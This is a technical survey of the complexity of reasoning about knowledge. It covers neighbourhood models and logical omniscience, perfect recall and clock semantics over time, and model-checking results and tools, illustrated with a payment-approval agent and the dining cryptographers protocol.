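In *On the complexity of epistemic reasoning*, Vardi (1989) studied the complexity of satisfiability when agents miss consequences of what they know. He found the problem to be in NP or PSPACE under every assumption he considered about agents' reasoning powers. Which of the two applies depends on whether agents can combine separate items of knowledge.

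The NP cases are easiest to follow in a procedure that Areces and Figueira describe. Here it is for one agent and the strict condition, with φ as the formula to be tested:

1. Guess a truth value for every subformula of φ. The guess must make φ true and treat "and" and "not" correctly, but it may give a formula K_a ψ either value, as if it were a basic proposition. This guess is the first world.
2. Look at each pair of formulas η and χ such that K_a η is true and K_a χ is false at a world. If η and χ have the same truth value at every world so far, guess a further world where their values differ. If there is no such guess, give up.
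3. Do the same for the new worlds, until no pair is left to separate.

The procedure has to separate the pairs because an agent that knows η must also know χ if the two are true at the same worlds. Once it has separated them, for each formula K_a η true at a world, it puts the set of worlds where η is true on agent a's list at that world. A formula that should be unknown there stays unknown, because the set of worlds where it is true differs from every set on the list.

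If the first guess for K_a p ∧ K_a q ∧ ¬K_a(p ∧ q) ∧ ¬K_a(p ∨ q) makes p and q true, the procedure needs a world where p is true and q is false to separate p from p ∧ q, and a world where q is true and p is false to separate p from p ∨ q. These two worlds also separate q from both compounds. If the agent knows nothing at the new worlds, no further pairs arise and the procedure stops with only worlds 1, 2 and 3 of the example. The procedure fails on K_a p ∧ ¬K_a ¬¬p because no guess can make p and ¬¬p differ.

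A formula φ has fewer than |φ| subformulas of the form K_a ψ, hence fewer than |φ|² pairs, and each pair requires at most one new world. This is Areces and Figueira's bound of order |φ|². A closer count gives a smaller bound. Let k be the number of subformulas of the form K_a ψ. Two of the k formulas inside those operators belong to the same group if they have the same truth value at every world guessed so far. The procedure adds a world only when it must separate two formulas in the same group, so every new world splits a group. There can never be more than k groups, so the procedure stops with at most k worlds (or one, if φ does not mention knowledge).

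For n = 20, the tree formula from the relational case contains 230 different subformulas of the form K_a ψ, so it has a neighbourhood model with at most 230 worlds. Every relational model of it has more than a million worlds.

Each world lists at most one set for each subformula K_a ψ, so at most k sets. Without this limit, even a model with few worlds could be too large, since 230 worlds have 2^230 sets. Areces and Figueira show that sets no formula describes can be deleted from any model without affecting the truth of any formula. With at most k sets per world, the whole model takes up about k³ bits, so an algorithm can guess it and run the labelling algorithm in polynomial time. Satisfiability is therefore in NP, and it is NP-hard because it includes propositional satisfiability.

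Areces and Figueira's procedure also handles an operator E, where Eψ means that ψ is true at some world of the model. It guesses at the start which formulas Eψ are true, keeps later guesses consistent with these, and adds one world for each true Eψ that still lacks an example. The problem remains NP-complete. With this operator a designer can state background rules such as ¬E(m ∧ ¬p), which means that there is no world where an approval message arrives without an approval. Spaan found that an operator of this kind makes satisfiability EXPTIME-hard for relational models in all but trivial cases. In neighbourhood models the rule adds almost no complexity, but it also has fewer consequences, because an agent need not know a background rule or draw any conclusion from it.

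### Why combining knowledge costs more

If the intersection of any two sets on a list must also be on the list, an agent that knows η_1, …, η_r also knows every conjunction of them. K_a χ can then be false only if χ differs from every one of these conjunctions, not just from each η_j. With r = 20, there are up to 1,048,575 conjunctions.

If the lists must also contain supersets, a single world where all of η_1, …, η_r are true and χ is false separates χ from every conjunction at once. But which world works depends on everything the agent knows at the world that needs it. With k formulas, the agent's knowledge can take up to 2^k combinations, and a world that works for one may not work for another. Without intersections, each new world depends on only one pair of formulas, so any later world with the same pair can reuse it, and the NP bound depends on this reuse.

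The tree formula grew in this way. At depth i the agent knew the values of q_1, …, q_i together, and every world it considered possible had to preserve all of them. If the agent cannot combine its knowledge, a new world has to preserve only one of those values, so a world from one branch can replace a world from another. Polynomial memory is still enough when the agent can combine its knowledge, because a program can search one branch at a time.

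### The effect of each closure condition

Logicians usually classify these logics by three conditions on the lists. Under M, a list that contains a set also contains its supersets. Under C, it contains the intersection of any two of its sets. Under N, it contains the set of all worlds. A modeller can impose any combination, so there are eight logics. The weakest, E, has no conditions and is complete for all neighbourhood models. *From Non-normality to Paranormality* (2026) uses neighbourhood semantics to study negation-like operators in E. The strongest logic, EMCN, has all three conditions and is the same as K.

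| Conditions | What the agent can do besides recognising equivalent sentences | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| none | nothing further | NP-complete |
| M | weaken what it knows, for example from p to p ∨ q | NP-complete |
| N | know every valid formula | NP-complete |
| M and N | both of these | NP-complete |
| C, without M and N both | combine two items into their conjunction | in PSPACE |
| M, C and N | draw every consequence, as in relational models | PSPACE-complete |

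*Hypersequent calculi for non-normal modal and deontic logics* (Dalmonte, Lellmann and colleagues, 2020) turned this division into proof systems. A sequent is a statement that if all formulas in one collection are true, at least one in another is. A hypersequent is a collection of sequents, and in a failed proof each sequent describes one world of a counterexample. The worlds form a flat collection rather than a tree because the search must compare every world with all the others, as in the procedure above. For logics without C, the search never needs to backtrack and meets the best possible bound, co-NP for validity. A single failed proof also yields a model in which the formula is false, so an engineer can see what went wrong. For logics with C, staying within polynomial memory requires another version of the rules, which may backtrack.

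If knowledge must be true, a world must belong to every set on its own list. The 2020 calculi also cover this condition, and without C the bound remains co-NP. Positive introspection, K_a φ → K_a K_a φ, does not raise the bound either. Kudinov and Rybakov (2025), in *Complexity of the variable-free fragments of non-normal modal logics (extended version)*, restate Vardi's result that E, EM, EN and EMN all remain co-NP-complete with this axiom added. So the introspection axiom does not account for the PSPACE-completeness of satisfiability in S4. Kopnev (2023), in *The Finite Model Property of Some Non-normal Modal Logics*, proved the finite model property when the same axiom is added to E, to E with M and C, and to E with M and true knowledge. His method adapts the folding argument for relational models.

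A very weak form of C is enough to make satisfiability PSPACE-complete again. Ågotnes and Wáng (2021), in *Somebody Knows*, study an operator S, where Sφ means that at least one of n agents knows φ. If only the agent knows that the payment is approved (p) and only the supervisor knows that the invoice is genuine (q), then S p and S q are true but S(p ∧ q) is false. So C fails for S, although M and N hold. But if there are only these two agents and one of them also knows a third proposition r, that one knows two of the three propositions, and therefore their conjunction. In general, out of any n + 1 propositions that somebody knows, there are two whose conjunction somebody knows. Ågotnes and Wáng proved that EMN with this principle generates exactly the valid formulas about S, and that satisfiability is PSPACE-complete for every n. Without the principle, it is NP-complete.

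Their hardness proof for two agents introduces a new proposition, c, and requires S c ∧ S ¬c. Knowledge here need not be true, so one agent can consider only worlds where c is true possible, while the other considers only worlds where c is false possible. As long as both agents consider some world possible, only the agent that knows c can make S(c ∧ φ) true. This formula therefore works like an ordinary knowledge operator applied to φ for that agent, and the proof can use it to rebuild the tree for quantified Boolean formulas.

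The same logic describes a single agent whose information sits in at most n separate "frames of mind", each logically perfect on its own. For any fixed n, reasoning about such an agent is in the same worst-case complexity class as reasoning about an undivided one. The principle disappears and the problem drops to NP only if the number of frames has no limit. Allen had published a weaker principle for these agents in 2005, under which an agent that knows p, q and r separately knows that at least two of them are true. Ågotnes and Wáng show with a counterexample that this is not enough to derive all the valid formulas.

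Limiting the number of basic propositions does not make the NP cases easier either. For E, EM, EN and EMN, Kudinov and Rybakov proved that validity remains co-NP-complete even for formulas with no basic propositions, built only from "true", "false", the connectives and K_a. They take a propositional formula and replace each variable with a different formula of this kind, chosen so that every combination of truth values can occur at some world. The result is valid exactly when the original is. S5 is a stronger logic, but it can be easier to check for requirements about one agent and a few facts. With one agent and a fixed number of basic propositions, S5 has only finitely many formulas that differ in meaning, so satisfiability takes only polynomial time.

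### How large a neighbourhood model can be

The input to model checking includes the model, with its lists written out. The labelling algorithm, adapted to lists as described earlier, takes time at most proportional to the length of this input model times |φ|.

That length is the difficulty. A neighbourhood model with 20 worlds can have 2^20 sets (about a million) at each world, or about 21 million in all for a single agent, while a relational model has at most 400 links. Even ordinary knowledge can require many sets. An agent that considers 2 out of 40 worlds possible knows every proposition true at both of them, so the neighbourhood model must list 2^38 sets, about 275 billion, where the relational model needs two links.

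Several methods shorten the lists. Under M, a model needs to store only the sets that include no other set on the list, provided it uses the loose truth condition. The agent with 40 worlds then needs one set. The saving is much smaller in the worst case, since with 20 worlds there can still be 184,756 sets, none of which includes another. For logics without M, Dalmonte, Lellmann and their colleagues use pairs of sets. The agent knows φ if, for some pair, φ is true throughout one set and false throughout the other, so a single pair can stand for many propositions.

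An engineer can also replace the list with a program that checks whether a given set is on it. The algorithm then runs this program once for each world and each subformula K_a ψ, so its running time depends on the program's speed. The same issue arises in Coalition Logic, a logic of what groups can bring about, because its models are also neighbourhood models.

### Does lower complexity mean a more realistic agent?

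NP-completeness measures how hard it is to reason about the agent, not how much work the agent does. Satisfiability is easier in E because E has fewer laws. Hardly anything follows when an agent knows p, so there is little to check when we suppose that it does not know something else. This would hold whether or not any reasoner resembled the agents in the models.

There is good reason to think that few do. Deciding whether two propositional sentences are equivalent is already co-NP-complete, yet an agent in a neighbourhood model always recognises when they are. The same agent may know p without knowing p ∨ q. A limited program would do the opposite, succeeding at short steps and failing at long ones. Artemov and Kuznets add that neighbourhood models seem to require a good deal of introspection. The sets on the list are sets of worlds from the whole model, so the agent must in some sense survey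 all the worlds, including those it does not consider possible.

Weaker closure also lets some contradictions go undetected. Dalmonte, Lellmann and colleagues discuss an example that goes back to Hansson. Someone has to keep a phone switched on, has to attend a child's school play, and must not do both. Any two of these obligations can be met together, but not all three. A logic without C can forbid impossible obligations and pairs of contradictory ones and still miss this conflict, unless it has a special rule for sets of three. The three obligations would then pass a satisfiability test, so a designer who uses the test to find conflicting requirements would miss the conflict.

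In relational logics, forbidding an agent to believe both p and ¬p is equivalent to forbidding it to believe p ∧ ¬p. The two prohibitions are not equivalent in neighbourhood models, where an agent may believe p and believe ¬p without believing p ∧ ¬p. *Provability interpretation of non-normal modal logics having neighborhood semantics* (2025) applies this distinction to formal theories, reading the operator as "the theory proves". The two prohibitions then correspond to two different ways of stating that the theory is consistent.

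Neighbourhood models fit better where the operator stands for something other than a reasoner's conclusions, such as evidence. *Evidence and plausibility in neighborhood structures* (van Benthem, Fernández-Duque and Pacuit, 2018) reads each set as a piece of evidence. Sources can be unreliable and contradict one another, so even an agent that reasons well can have evidence for p and evidence for q without having any for p ∧ q. On this reading, the payment agent in the example has two documents, and whether it should combine them depends on how far it can trust them.

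Ability is another such case. *Non-Normal Modal Description Logics (Extended Version)* (Dalmonte, Mazzullo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a seller who can confirm an order, partially confirm it or reject it. C would imply that the seller can do all three at once. The paper combines neighbourhood models with description logics, which are languages for classifying objects and their relations, and this combination raises the complexity. Its procedures for satisfiability run in NEXPTIME. If the modal operators may apply only to whole statements and not to descriptions of objects, the problem is EXPTIME-complete in the cases the paper settles. An NP result for propositional formulas is therefore little guide to the complexity of a specification that has to describe customers, products and orders.

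### Measuring omniscience by the length of proofs

Artemov and Kuznets doubt that any list of permitted and forbidden inferences can solve the problem, because an agent that can take every small step can, in principle, reach every conclusion, and an agent that cannot take the small steps is not rational. *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem* (Artemov and Kuznets, 2009) proposes measuring effort instead. A system is free of logical omniscience if, for every valid formula stating that the agent knows F, F has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of that formula. A stronger test requires an algorithm that finds such a proof in polynomial time.

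The usual logics of knowledge fail the first test unless NP = co-NP. If F is valid in S5, so is K_a F, which is one symbol longer. If S5 passed the test, every valid F would therefore have a proof of length polynomial in |F|. An algorithm could guess the proof and check it, so validity would be in NP. But validity in S5 includes validity in propositional logic, which is co-NP-complete, so NP would equal co-NP. By similar reasoning, S5 fails the stronger test unless P = NP.

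EN and EMN fail in the same way, because condition N makes K_a F valid whenever F is. E passes only because an agent's list may be empty, so no formula K_a F is valid and there is nothing to test. This does not satisfy Artemov and Kuznets, who hold that a rational agent should be able to come to know every valid formula.

Artemov and Kuznets solve this by writing the reasons into the formula. In justification logic, t : F means that t is a justification for F, and t records how the agent reached F. Suppose the payment agent has a justification s for "if the message has arrived, the payment is approved" and a justification t for "the message has arrived". Then s · t is a justification for "the payment is approved", and it records that the agent applied s to t. Each further inference makes the term longer. A program can find a proof of F from t : F just by following the term. Artemov and Kuznets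 proved that the justification versions of K, T, S4 and several other logics pass even the stronger test, provided that the formula also states which axioms the basic justifications stand for. They left out S5 because too little was known about its justification versions.

This does not make the agent less capable. Erasing the terms from the valid formulas of the Logic of Proofs, the justification version of S4, gives exactly the valid formulas of S4. Everything that an S4 agent is certain to know therefore has a justification, but unless NP = co-NP, some short formulas have only extremely long justifications. As an illustration, Artemov and Kuznets note that stating Fermat's Last Theorem never helped anyone prove it, whereas the proof term that the program Coq produced for the four-colour theorem contains enough information for another computer to reconstruct the proof.

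*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) attaches resource requirements to evidence instead of inference. A piece of evidence is again a set of worlds, and the model records which budgets of time, memory or energy are sufficient to observe it. The operators also carry a budget, so a formula can express that the agent could find out about the approval in principle but not within its budget. However, because the requirements are attached to sets of worlds, the same budgets are sufficient for equivalent sentences. Artemov and Kuznets raised this objection in 2014 against an earlier logic of resources, in which any budget that was enough to avoid losing at tic-tac-toe would also have been enough for chess.

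## Knowledge over time and the cost of memory, since 1989

All the models so far describe a single moment. In a running system, an agent gains information as messages arrive and may later lose it, so what it knows depends on how much of its past it remembers.

The usual model of knowledge over time is the interpreted system, as defined in Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi's *Complete Axiomatizations for Reasoning About Knowledge and Time*. A run describes one complete course of events by assigning a global state to each moment 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. A global state consists of a local state for each agent and a state of the environment, which covers everything else, such as messages in transit. A point is a run paired with a moment. Agent i knows φ at a point if φ is true at every point, in any run and at any moment, where i has the same local state.

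An interpreted system is therefore a relational model whose worlds are points. Having the same local state is an equivalence relation, so the logic of knowledge is still S5. The modeller no longer draws the links between worlds by hand, because they follow from what goes into the local states.

### Three kinds of memory

Suppose the payment network no longer loses messages. At the first step the supervisor either approves the payment or refuses it. An approval puts a message on the agent's screen, which disappears one step later, and a refusal produces no message. The system has four states:

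- s0: no decision yet, blank screen.
- s1: approved, message on the screen.
- s2: approved, screen blank again.
- s3: refused, blank screen.

The two runs are s0, s1, s2, s2, … and s0, s3, s3, s3, …. At moment 2 of the first run, the agent's knowledge depends on what its local state contains.

| Local state | States the agent considers possible | Does it know that there is a decision? | Does it know that the payment is approved? |
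|---|---|---|---|
| the current screen | s0, s2, s3 | no | no |
| the current screen and the time | s2, s3 | yes | no |
| every screen so far | s2 | yes | yes |

The second row shows the clock semantics and the third shows perfect recall. On the other run, the agent with a clock sees a blank screen at moment 1 and knows that the supervisor refused. One step later it no longer knows this, because by then the screen would also be blank after an approval. An agent with perfect recall and a clock never loses knowledge in this way. If it knows that φ will be true at the next moment, then at the next moment it knows φ, or K_a Xφ → X K_a φ, where X means "at the next moment". Halpern and colleagues proved that adding this principle to S5 and the ordinary laws of time is enough to derive every formula valid for such agents, as long as the language has no common knowledge.

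Perfect recall also has an asynchronous version, in which the agent notices only changes in what it sees. After a refusal the screen never changes, and this agent cannot tell how long the screen has stayed the same, so it never finds out that the supervisor has decided.

### Ninety-six logics

In 1989 Joseph Halpern and Moshe Vardi set out to classify the complexity of satisfiability for logics of knowledge and time. They considered four assumptions, each of which may hold or not:

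- perfect recall;
- no learning, which means that an agent never comes to rule out a run that it once considered possible;
- synchrony, which means that every agent always knows the time;
- a unique initial state, which means that all runs start in the same global state.

The sixteen combinations and six languages make 96 logics. Half of the languages describe time as a single line and half let it branch into alternative futures. These are the main linear-time results, as Halpern and colleagues summarise them:

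| Assumptions | One agent | Several agents | Several agents with common knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither perfect recall nor no learning | PSPACE | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| perfect recall | doubly exponential time | tower of exponentials | undecidable |
| no learning | EXPSPACE | tower of exponentials | undecidable |
| perfect recall, no learning, unique initial state | EXPSPACE | undecidable | undecidable |
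| no learning, synchrony, unique initial state | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |

In the first two rows, adding synchrony or a unique initial state does not change the complexity class. A tower of exponentials is a number such as 2^(2^(2^n)), and here its height grows with the formula's alternation depth. This depth is one for a single knowledge operator and increases by one each time nested operators switch from one agent to another, so K_s K_a p has depth two and K_a ¬K_a p has depth one. For perfect recall, the tower has one more level than the alternation depth.

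The complexity in the first row is relatively low because what an agent knows at one moment does not constrain what it knows at the next. The axioms for knowledge and the axioms for time are enough to prove every valid formula, with no axioms linking the two. With common knowledge, the problem is in EXPTIME, as it is without time.

In the undecidable cases, no program can even list the valid formulas, so no system of axioms can generate them all.

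### How runs encode a computation

The undecidability proof uses knowledge to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. A configuration records what is on the tape, where the machine is reading and which internal state it is in. In Spaan's version of the construction, each run represents one configuration, and successive moments in the run represent successive cells of the tape.

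Links between runs represent the steps of the computation. From each run, following one agent's link and then a second agent's link leads to a run that should contain the next configuration. As in the tree for two S5 agents, a marker proposition gives the links a direction, here by distinguishing the runs at either end of this pair of links from the run between them. Each cell's next contents depend only on that cell and its neighbours, so a fairly short formula can state the rules. Making this formula common knowledge applies the rules to every run in the chain, however long the chain is.

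The construction depends on perfect recall. Suppose an agent with a clock cannot distinguish two runs at moment 50. If it has perfect recall, it could not distinguish them at moments 0 to 49 either, so the same two runs are linked at all of the first 51 cells. Without perfect recall, the link at moment 50 might lead to one run and the link at moment 49 to another. Every cell could then obey the rules even though no single run contained the whole next configuration.

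The finished formula is satisfiable exactly when the machine, started on an empty tape, can run forever and return to its starting state infinitely often. No algorithm can decide whether a machine can do this, and the problem is harder than deciding whether a machine halts.

Without common knowledge, a formula cannot describe the whole chain, and the problem is usually decidable, but its complexity is still a tower of exponentials. Spaan proved the same undecidability result for linear time with "sometimes" as the only temporal operator, refuting Halpern and Vardi's conjecture that restricting the temporal operators would help. She attributes the undecidability to combining assumptions such as perfect recall with the ability to make general statements.

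The last two rows of the table show that an additional assumption can make satisfiability harder or easier. If agents cannot tell any two runs apart at the start, never learn, and always know the time, they can only ever know the time and what holds in all runs at that time. All agents then know the same things, so common knowledge adds nothing, and the problem is in EXPSPACE. If the agents instead have perfect recall but no clock, the problem is undecidable even without common knowledge.

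*CTL* is a branching-time logic in which every temporal operator comes with "in all futures" or "in some future". *Revisiting satisfiability and model-checking for CTLK with synchrony and perfect recall* (2008) proves that satisfiability for CTL with knowledge is undecidable under synchronous perfect recall, even without common knowledge. But Spaan's list of the cases that Halpern and Vardi found undecidable does not include this one. Presumably the two analyses admit different models.

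### Checking a system one set of states at a time

Model checking starts from a particular system, which the engineer describes by a finite list of states, the possible transitions between them and what each agent observes in each state. The system may still have infinitely many runs. An agent with perfect recall may have infinitely many local states, so the labelling algorithm cannot visit every point.

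There is no difficulty if agents use only their current observation, because two points with the same state are alike in everything that matters. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* (2024) collects the results for this and the other kinds of memory, covering CTL, LTL (which describes what happens along a single run), and CTL* (which combines the two freely).

| Memory | CTL with knowledge | LTL or CTL* with knowledge | Effect of adding common knowledge |
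|---|---|---|---|
| current observation | P | PSPACE-complete | none |
| current observation and clock | in PSPACE, exact class open | PSPACE-complete | none |
| perfect recall, alternation depth k | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete | (k − 1)-EXPSPACE-complete | undecidable |

Here 0-EXPSPACE is PSPACE, 1-EXPSPACE is EXPSPACE, and each further level adds one more exponential to the memory bound. All the bounds are functions of the number of states in the system, not of the length of a succinct description.

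When agents have a clock, the program must track the set of states the system could be in at each moment. In the example, this set is {s0} at moment 0, {s1, s3} at moment 1 and {s2, s3} from then on. An agent considers possible the members of the set that fit its current observation. Each set determines the next, and a system with 10 states has only 1,024 sets of states, so the sequence must start to repeat within 1,024 steps. Every agent's knowledge comes from the same set, so the program doesn't have to track anything more for nested knowledge or even common knowledge.

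In *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking* (2010), Huang and van der Meyden analysed the clock semantics for branching time. To handle CTL*, they added an agent that observes the complete state. "φ holds in all possible futures" then becomes "the new agent knows φ", so the known PSPACE bound for LTL with knowledge carries over.

They also announced that model checking CTL with knowledge is PSPACE-complete, but *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* corrects this, after an exchange with van der Meyden. Their proof shows only that the problem is hard for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes that starts with NP and lies within PSPACE. A polynomial-time algorithm for the problem would still imply P = NP.

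Huang and van der Meyden also found a fragment that is easier to check, whose formulas can refer only to the next moment and to what is true at some or all reachable points. A polynomial-time algorithm with access to a solver for NP problems can check these formulas. The fragment can express many safety requirements, such as "The agent never pays without knowing of the approval."

### Why perfect recall builds a tower

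For each agent with perfect recall, the program keeps a set of the states that agent considers possible. When the system takes a step, the program collects all successors of these states and keeps those that fit what the agent now sees. It does not need to store earlier observations, because the set already reflects them. In the example, the agent starts with {s0}, whose successors are s1 and s3. If a message appears, only s1 remains. Its only successor is s2, so after the next step the agent still knows that the payment is approved, although the screen is blank.

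For a system with 10 states, there are again at most 1,024 such sets. Each state of a new model can therefore combine an original state with one set for each agent. With two agents, the new model has at most 10 × 1,024 × 1,024 states, or about 10.5 million. In this model, the current observation and current sets are enough to evaluate any formula of alternation depth one.

They are not enough for K_s K_a p. The supervisor's set shows which states the supervisor considers possible, but the agent may have reached the same state through different observations and so have different sets. To check whether K_a p holds throughout, the program must also record what the supervisor considers possible about the agent's set. It therefore marks where K_a p is true in the new model, treats the mark as a basic proposition, and repeats the construction. The second model has up to 10.5 million × 2^(21 million)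 states, a number with about 6.3 million digits. Every further switch between agents in the formula adds another exponential. Nesting operators for the same agent adds no further exponential, because the agent knows the same things at all points it cannot distinguish.

Most of these combinations may never occur in a given system, so the figures are upper limits. But logicians have known since 1999 that in the worst case, no tower of exponentials of fixed height is enough for all formulas. Exactly how much each alternation raises the complexity remained an open question for about twenty years.

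*On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* settles this question. For depth one, its algorithm avoids constructing the model of 10.5 million states by guessing a run step by step and storing only the current state, the current sets and a counter, which fit into polynomial memory. For depth k, it first repeats the construction of a larger model k − 1 times. The matching lower bound comes from the problem of covering a grid with coloured tiles so that touching edges have the same colour, where the width of a row is a tower of exponentials. This bound already holds for two agents and a single fixed formula at each depth. Checking a short requirement can therefore still be hard, because the difficulty can come entirely from the size of the system.

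Restricting the form of a specification can make it easier to check. *Non-elementary speed up for model checking synchronous perfect recall*, by Cohen and Lomuscio, studies a logic of knowledge and past time. It shows that the complexity of checking positive specifications is polynomial in the size of the system, however deeply the knowledge operators nest, and that for negative ones it is exponential.

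Positive formulas are plausibly easier to check, as the requirement that K_s K_a p always hold illustrates. A violation consists of three histories of equal length, where the supervisor cannot tell the first from the second, the agent cannot tell the second from the third, and p is false at the end of the third. A program can look for a violation by extending all three histories together and remembering only their latest states. With 10 states, that makes 1,000 triples, and the tower of exponentials does not arise. The rule "Pay only if you know of the approval" has this positive form, but "Ask the supervisor only if you do not know" does not.

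The asynchronous version of perfect recall has the same bounds. After each visible change, the program also adds to the set every state the system could reach without a further change in what the agent sees, because any number of steps may pass without the agent noticing.

### Common knowledge and "until"

With perfect recall, model checking is undecidable if the language contains both common knowledge and the operator "until", where "φ until ψ" means that ψ eventually becomes true and φ holds up to then. "Eventually" is a special case of "until". With only one of the two, the problem is decidable. Without common knowledge, its complexity is the tower described above. With common knowledge but without "until", a formula can refer only to a fixed number of steps ahead, and the problem is PSPACE-complete in synchronous systems.

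Undecidability arises much as it did for satisfiability. A finite history is a string of states, so it can encode a configuration of a Turing machine. Suppose some histories encode two successive configurations side by side, and others encode only one. One agent cannot tell a pair from its first configuration alone, and the other cannot tell it from its second. Alternating between the two agents then leads from each configuration to the next, and the statement that common knowledge does not rule out halting covers chains of any length. The length of the history limits how much tape the machine can use, but "eventually" lets the formula express that some length is enough. Checking with perfect recall becomes even harder when the logic can also express which strategies agents have.

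Model checking is easier when agents never learn. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* proves that, under synchronous perfect recall, this assumption lowers the complexity to PSPACE, even with common knowledge. The same assumption often made satisfiability harder, because it narrows the search to models that are harder to build. In model checking, the engineer supplies the model, so restricting the models can only remove hard cases. As of 2024, it was still unknown whether model checking is decidable for asynchronous perfect recall with no learning and common knowledge.

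### When the agent has to be 99 per cent sure

A designer might prefer a rule such as "pay only if the probability of approval is at least 0.99". Van der Meyden and Patra (2016) studied such rules in *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic (Extended Abstract)*, for finite systems in which every transition has a fixed probability. The agent's probability for a statement φ is the probability of φ given the agent's local state.

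With perfect recall, model checking is undecidable even for very simple formulas about one agent's probability. Without probabilities, model checking for one agent with perfect recall needs only polynomial memory. The difference arises because 10 states have 1,024 subsets but infinitely many probability distributions, so tracking the agent's beliefs may never lead back to an earlier situation. An agent's observations can encode any string of symbols, and no algorithm can decide in general whether some string will raise a probability above a given threshold. The problem is decidable if formulas can look ahead only a fixed number of steps.

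Under the clock semantics, the probability that the system is in a given state at moment n follows a linear recurrence, so each value is a fixed combination of earlier ones, as in the Fibonacci sequence. Whether the probability is ever exactly one half is then an instance of the Skolem problem, the number theory problem of whether such a sequence ever reaches zero. When van der Meyden and Patra wrote, this problem had been open since the 1930s. Earlier work avoided it for one logic of probability and time by excluding certain thresholds, and the excluded set can be made as small as one likes. But formulas about what an agent believes may multiply several probabilities together, and van der Meyden and Patra proved that a simple class of formulas with such products is undecidable outright.

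### Transcripts and windows

An agent that keeps a full transcript and consults all of it can be modeled as having perfect recall. If every step adds an entry, even when nothing has changed, the agent can tell the time from the transcript's length, so the synchronous version applies. The asynchronous version applies when the agent records only changes, without time stamps. The model stops fitting once storage runs out, since perfect recall in general requires unboundedly many local states. The model also assumes that the agent knows everything that follows from its transcript, and whether a local state captures what a neural network knows is a separate question.

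An agent that keeps only its most recent observations does not have perfect recall, however long the window. To check such an agent, the engineer can make the window part of the system's state and then treat the agent as having no other memory. *On the Complexity of Model Checking Knowledge and Time* states that the model then grows exponentially with the length of the window. With 10 states and a window of 3, there are at most 1,000 sequences to distinguish, but with a window of 20 there may be 10^20. If the requirement has no nested knowledge, this model can be far larger than the one for perfect recall, which has 1,024 sets of states. Once knowledge is nested deeply enough, perfect recall produces the larger model, because its size grows as a tower of exponentials rather than a single one.

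An agent that replaces old entries with a summary needs similar treatment. If the summary can take only finitely many values, the engineer can model it as a finite-state machine that runs alongside the system. For a fixed number of agents, the check is then in the same complexity class as it is for agents without memory, though its input now includes the machines.

The safe assumption about memory depends on the requirement. If the payment agent must know of the approval when it pays, the engineer should assume no more memory than the agent is certain to have. A check under perfect recall may show that the agent always knows, but that result does not carry over to an agent with a limited window, which may have lost the approval by then. If an eavesdropper must not learn a secret, the engineer should assume perfect recall, because an eavesdropper who cannot work out the secret from everything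 it has observed cannot work it out from the last twenty observations either.

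## Model-checking tools and the strategic abilities of agents, since 1991

In 1991 Halpern and Vardi proposed that engineers check requirements about knowledge against models instead of trying to prove them. Proving that a requirement follows from a description of the system means deciding validity. With perfect recall, the time this takes can grow as a tower of exponentials, and some cases are undecidable. Lomuscio and Penczek recall in *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (2015) that theorem proving for these logics attracted little interest, partly because of its complexity. Even so, researchers did not apply model checking to knowledge until the very end of the 1990s.

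Peter Gammie and Ron van der Meyden presented the model-checking tool MCK in 2004. Alessio Lomuscio, Hongyang Qu and Franco Raimondi developed another, MCMAS, and Wojciech Penczek's group in Warsaw developed a third, VerICS.

The dining cryptographers protocol is a standard test case for such tools. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency has paid for their dinner. They want to find out whether the agency paid, without revealing which cryptographer did if it was one of them. Each flips a coin that only the flipper and one neighbour can see, so everyone sees two coins. Each then announces whether these two coins show the same side, but a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite of the truth.

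If everyone is honest, the number of "different" announcements is even, because the side showing must change an even number of times around the table to return to where it started. An odd number therefore means that one of the three paid. The other two still do not know who paid, because for each of them the answer depends on the one coin they cannot see.

Two formulas in the logic of knowledge and time express the requirement, and both hold. If the number is odd and cryptographer i did not pay, then i knows that one of the others paid but does not know which. If the number is even, it is common knowledge that none of them paid. With three cryptographers there are 32 starting situations, because the coins can fall in 8 ways and there are 4 possible payers. With 35 cryptographers there are more than a trillion.

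### Checking a system from its description

Model-checking tools take a program as input rather than a list of states, since 40 Boolean variables are enough to describe about 10^12 states. This succinct input gives only the variables and rules, whereas an explicit input describes the system state by state. The labelling algorithm can therefore take time exponential in the length of a succinct input.

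In *The complexity of model checking concurrent programs against CTLK specifications*, Lomuscio and Raimondi measured the difficulty of model checking against the size of the succinct input. Their systems consist of several small programs running concurrently, each with its own list of states. Programs that share an action all perform it together, while the others stay in their current states. Twenty programs with four states each have 4^20 global states, or about 10^12, but the description lists only 80 states. A program cannot tell two global states apart if its own state is the same in both.

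Model checking CTL with knowledge is PSPACE-complete for such systems. Adding knowledge does not raise the complexity class, because model checking CTL alone was already known to be PSPACE-complete for concurrent programs, even when the formula is fixed.

The algorithm that establishes the upper bound stores only a few global states at once, and with twenty programs each state takes 40 bits. To show that K_i φ is false at a state, it guesses another reachable state in which program i looks the same and verifies that φ is false there. To show that φ can stay true forever, it guesses a path one step at a time, keeping only the latest state and a count of the steps. There are at most 2^40 states, so a 41-bit counter is enough. Once the count exceeds the number of states, the path must have visited some state twice, and the system can repeat the loop between those two visits forever.

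Walter Savitch's theorem makes it possible to eliminate the guesses by roughly squaring the memory. To test whether one state leads to another within 2^40 steps, a program tries every state as the halfway point and tests the two halves one after the other, reusing the same memory. After 40 halvings only single steps remain, so the program has to store about 40 states of 40 bits each, but it takes far too long to be practical.

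### Decision diagrams, abstraction and bounded search

Practical tools use more memory to save time. MCMAS stores sets of states as ordered binary decision diagrams, which are charts of yes-or-no tests on the variables in a fixed order. For example, a full decision tree for the set of states where a ∨ (b ∧ c) is true has seven tests. But if a is true, b and c don't matter, and if a and b are both false, c doesn't matter. Leaving out the unnecessary tests and merging identical parts reduces the tree to three tests.

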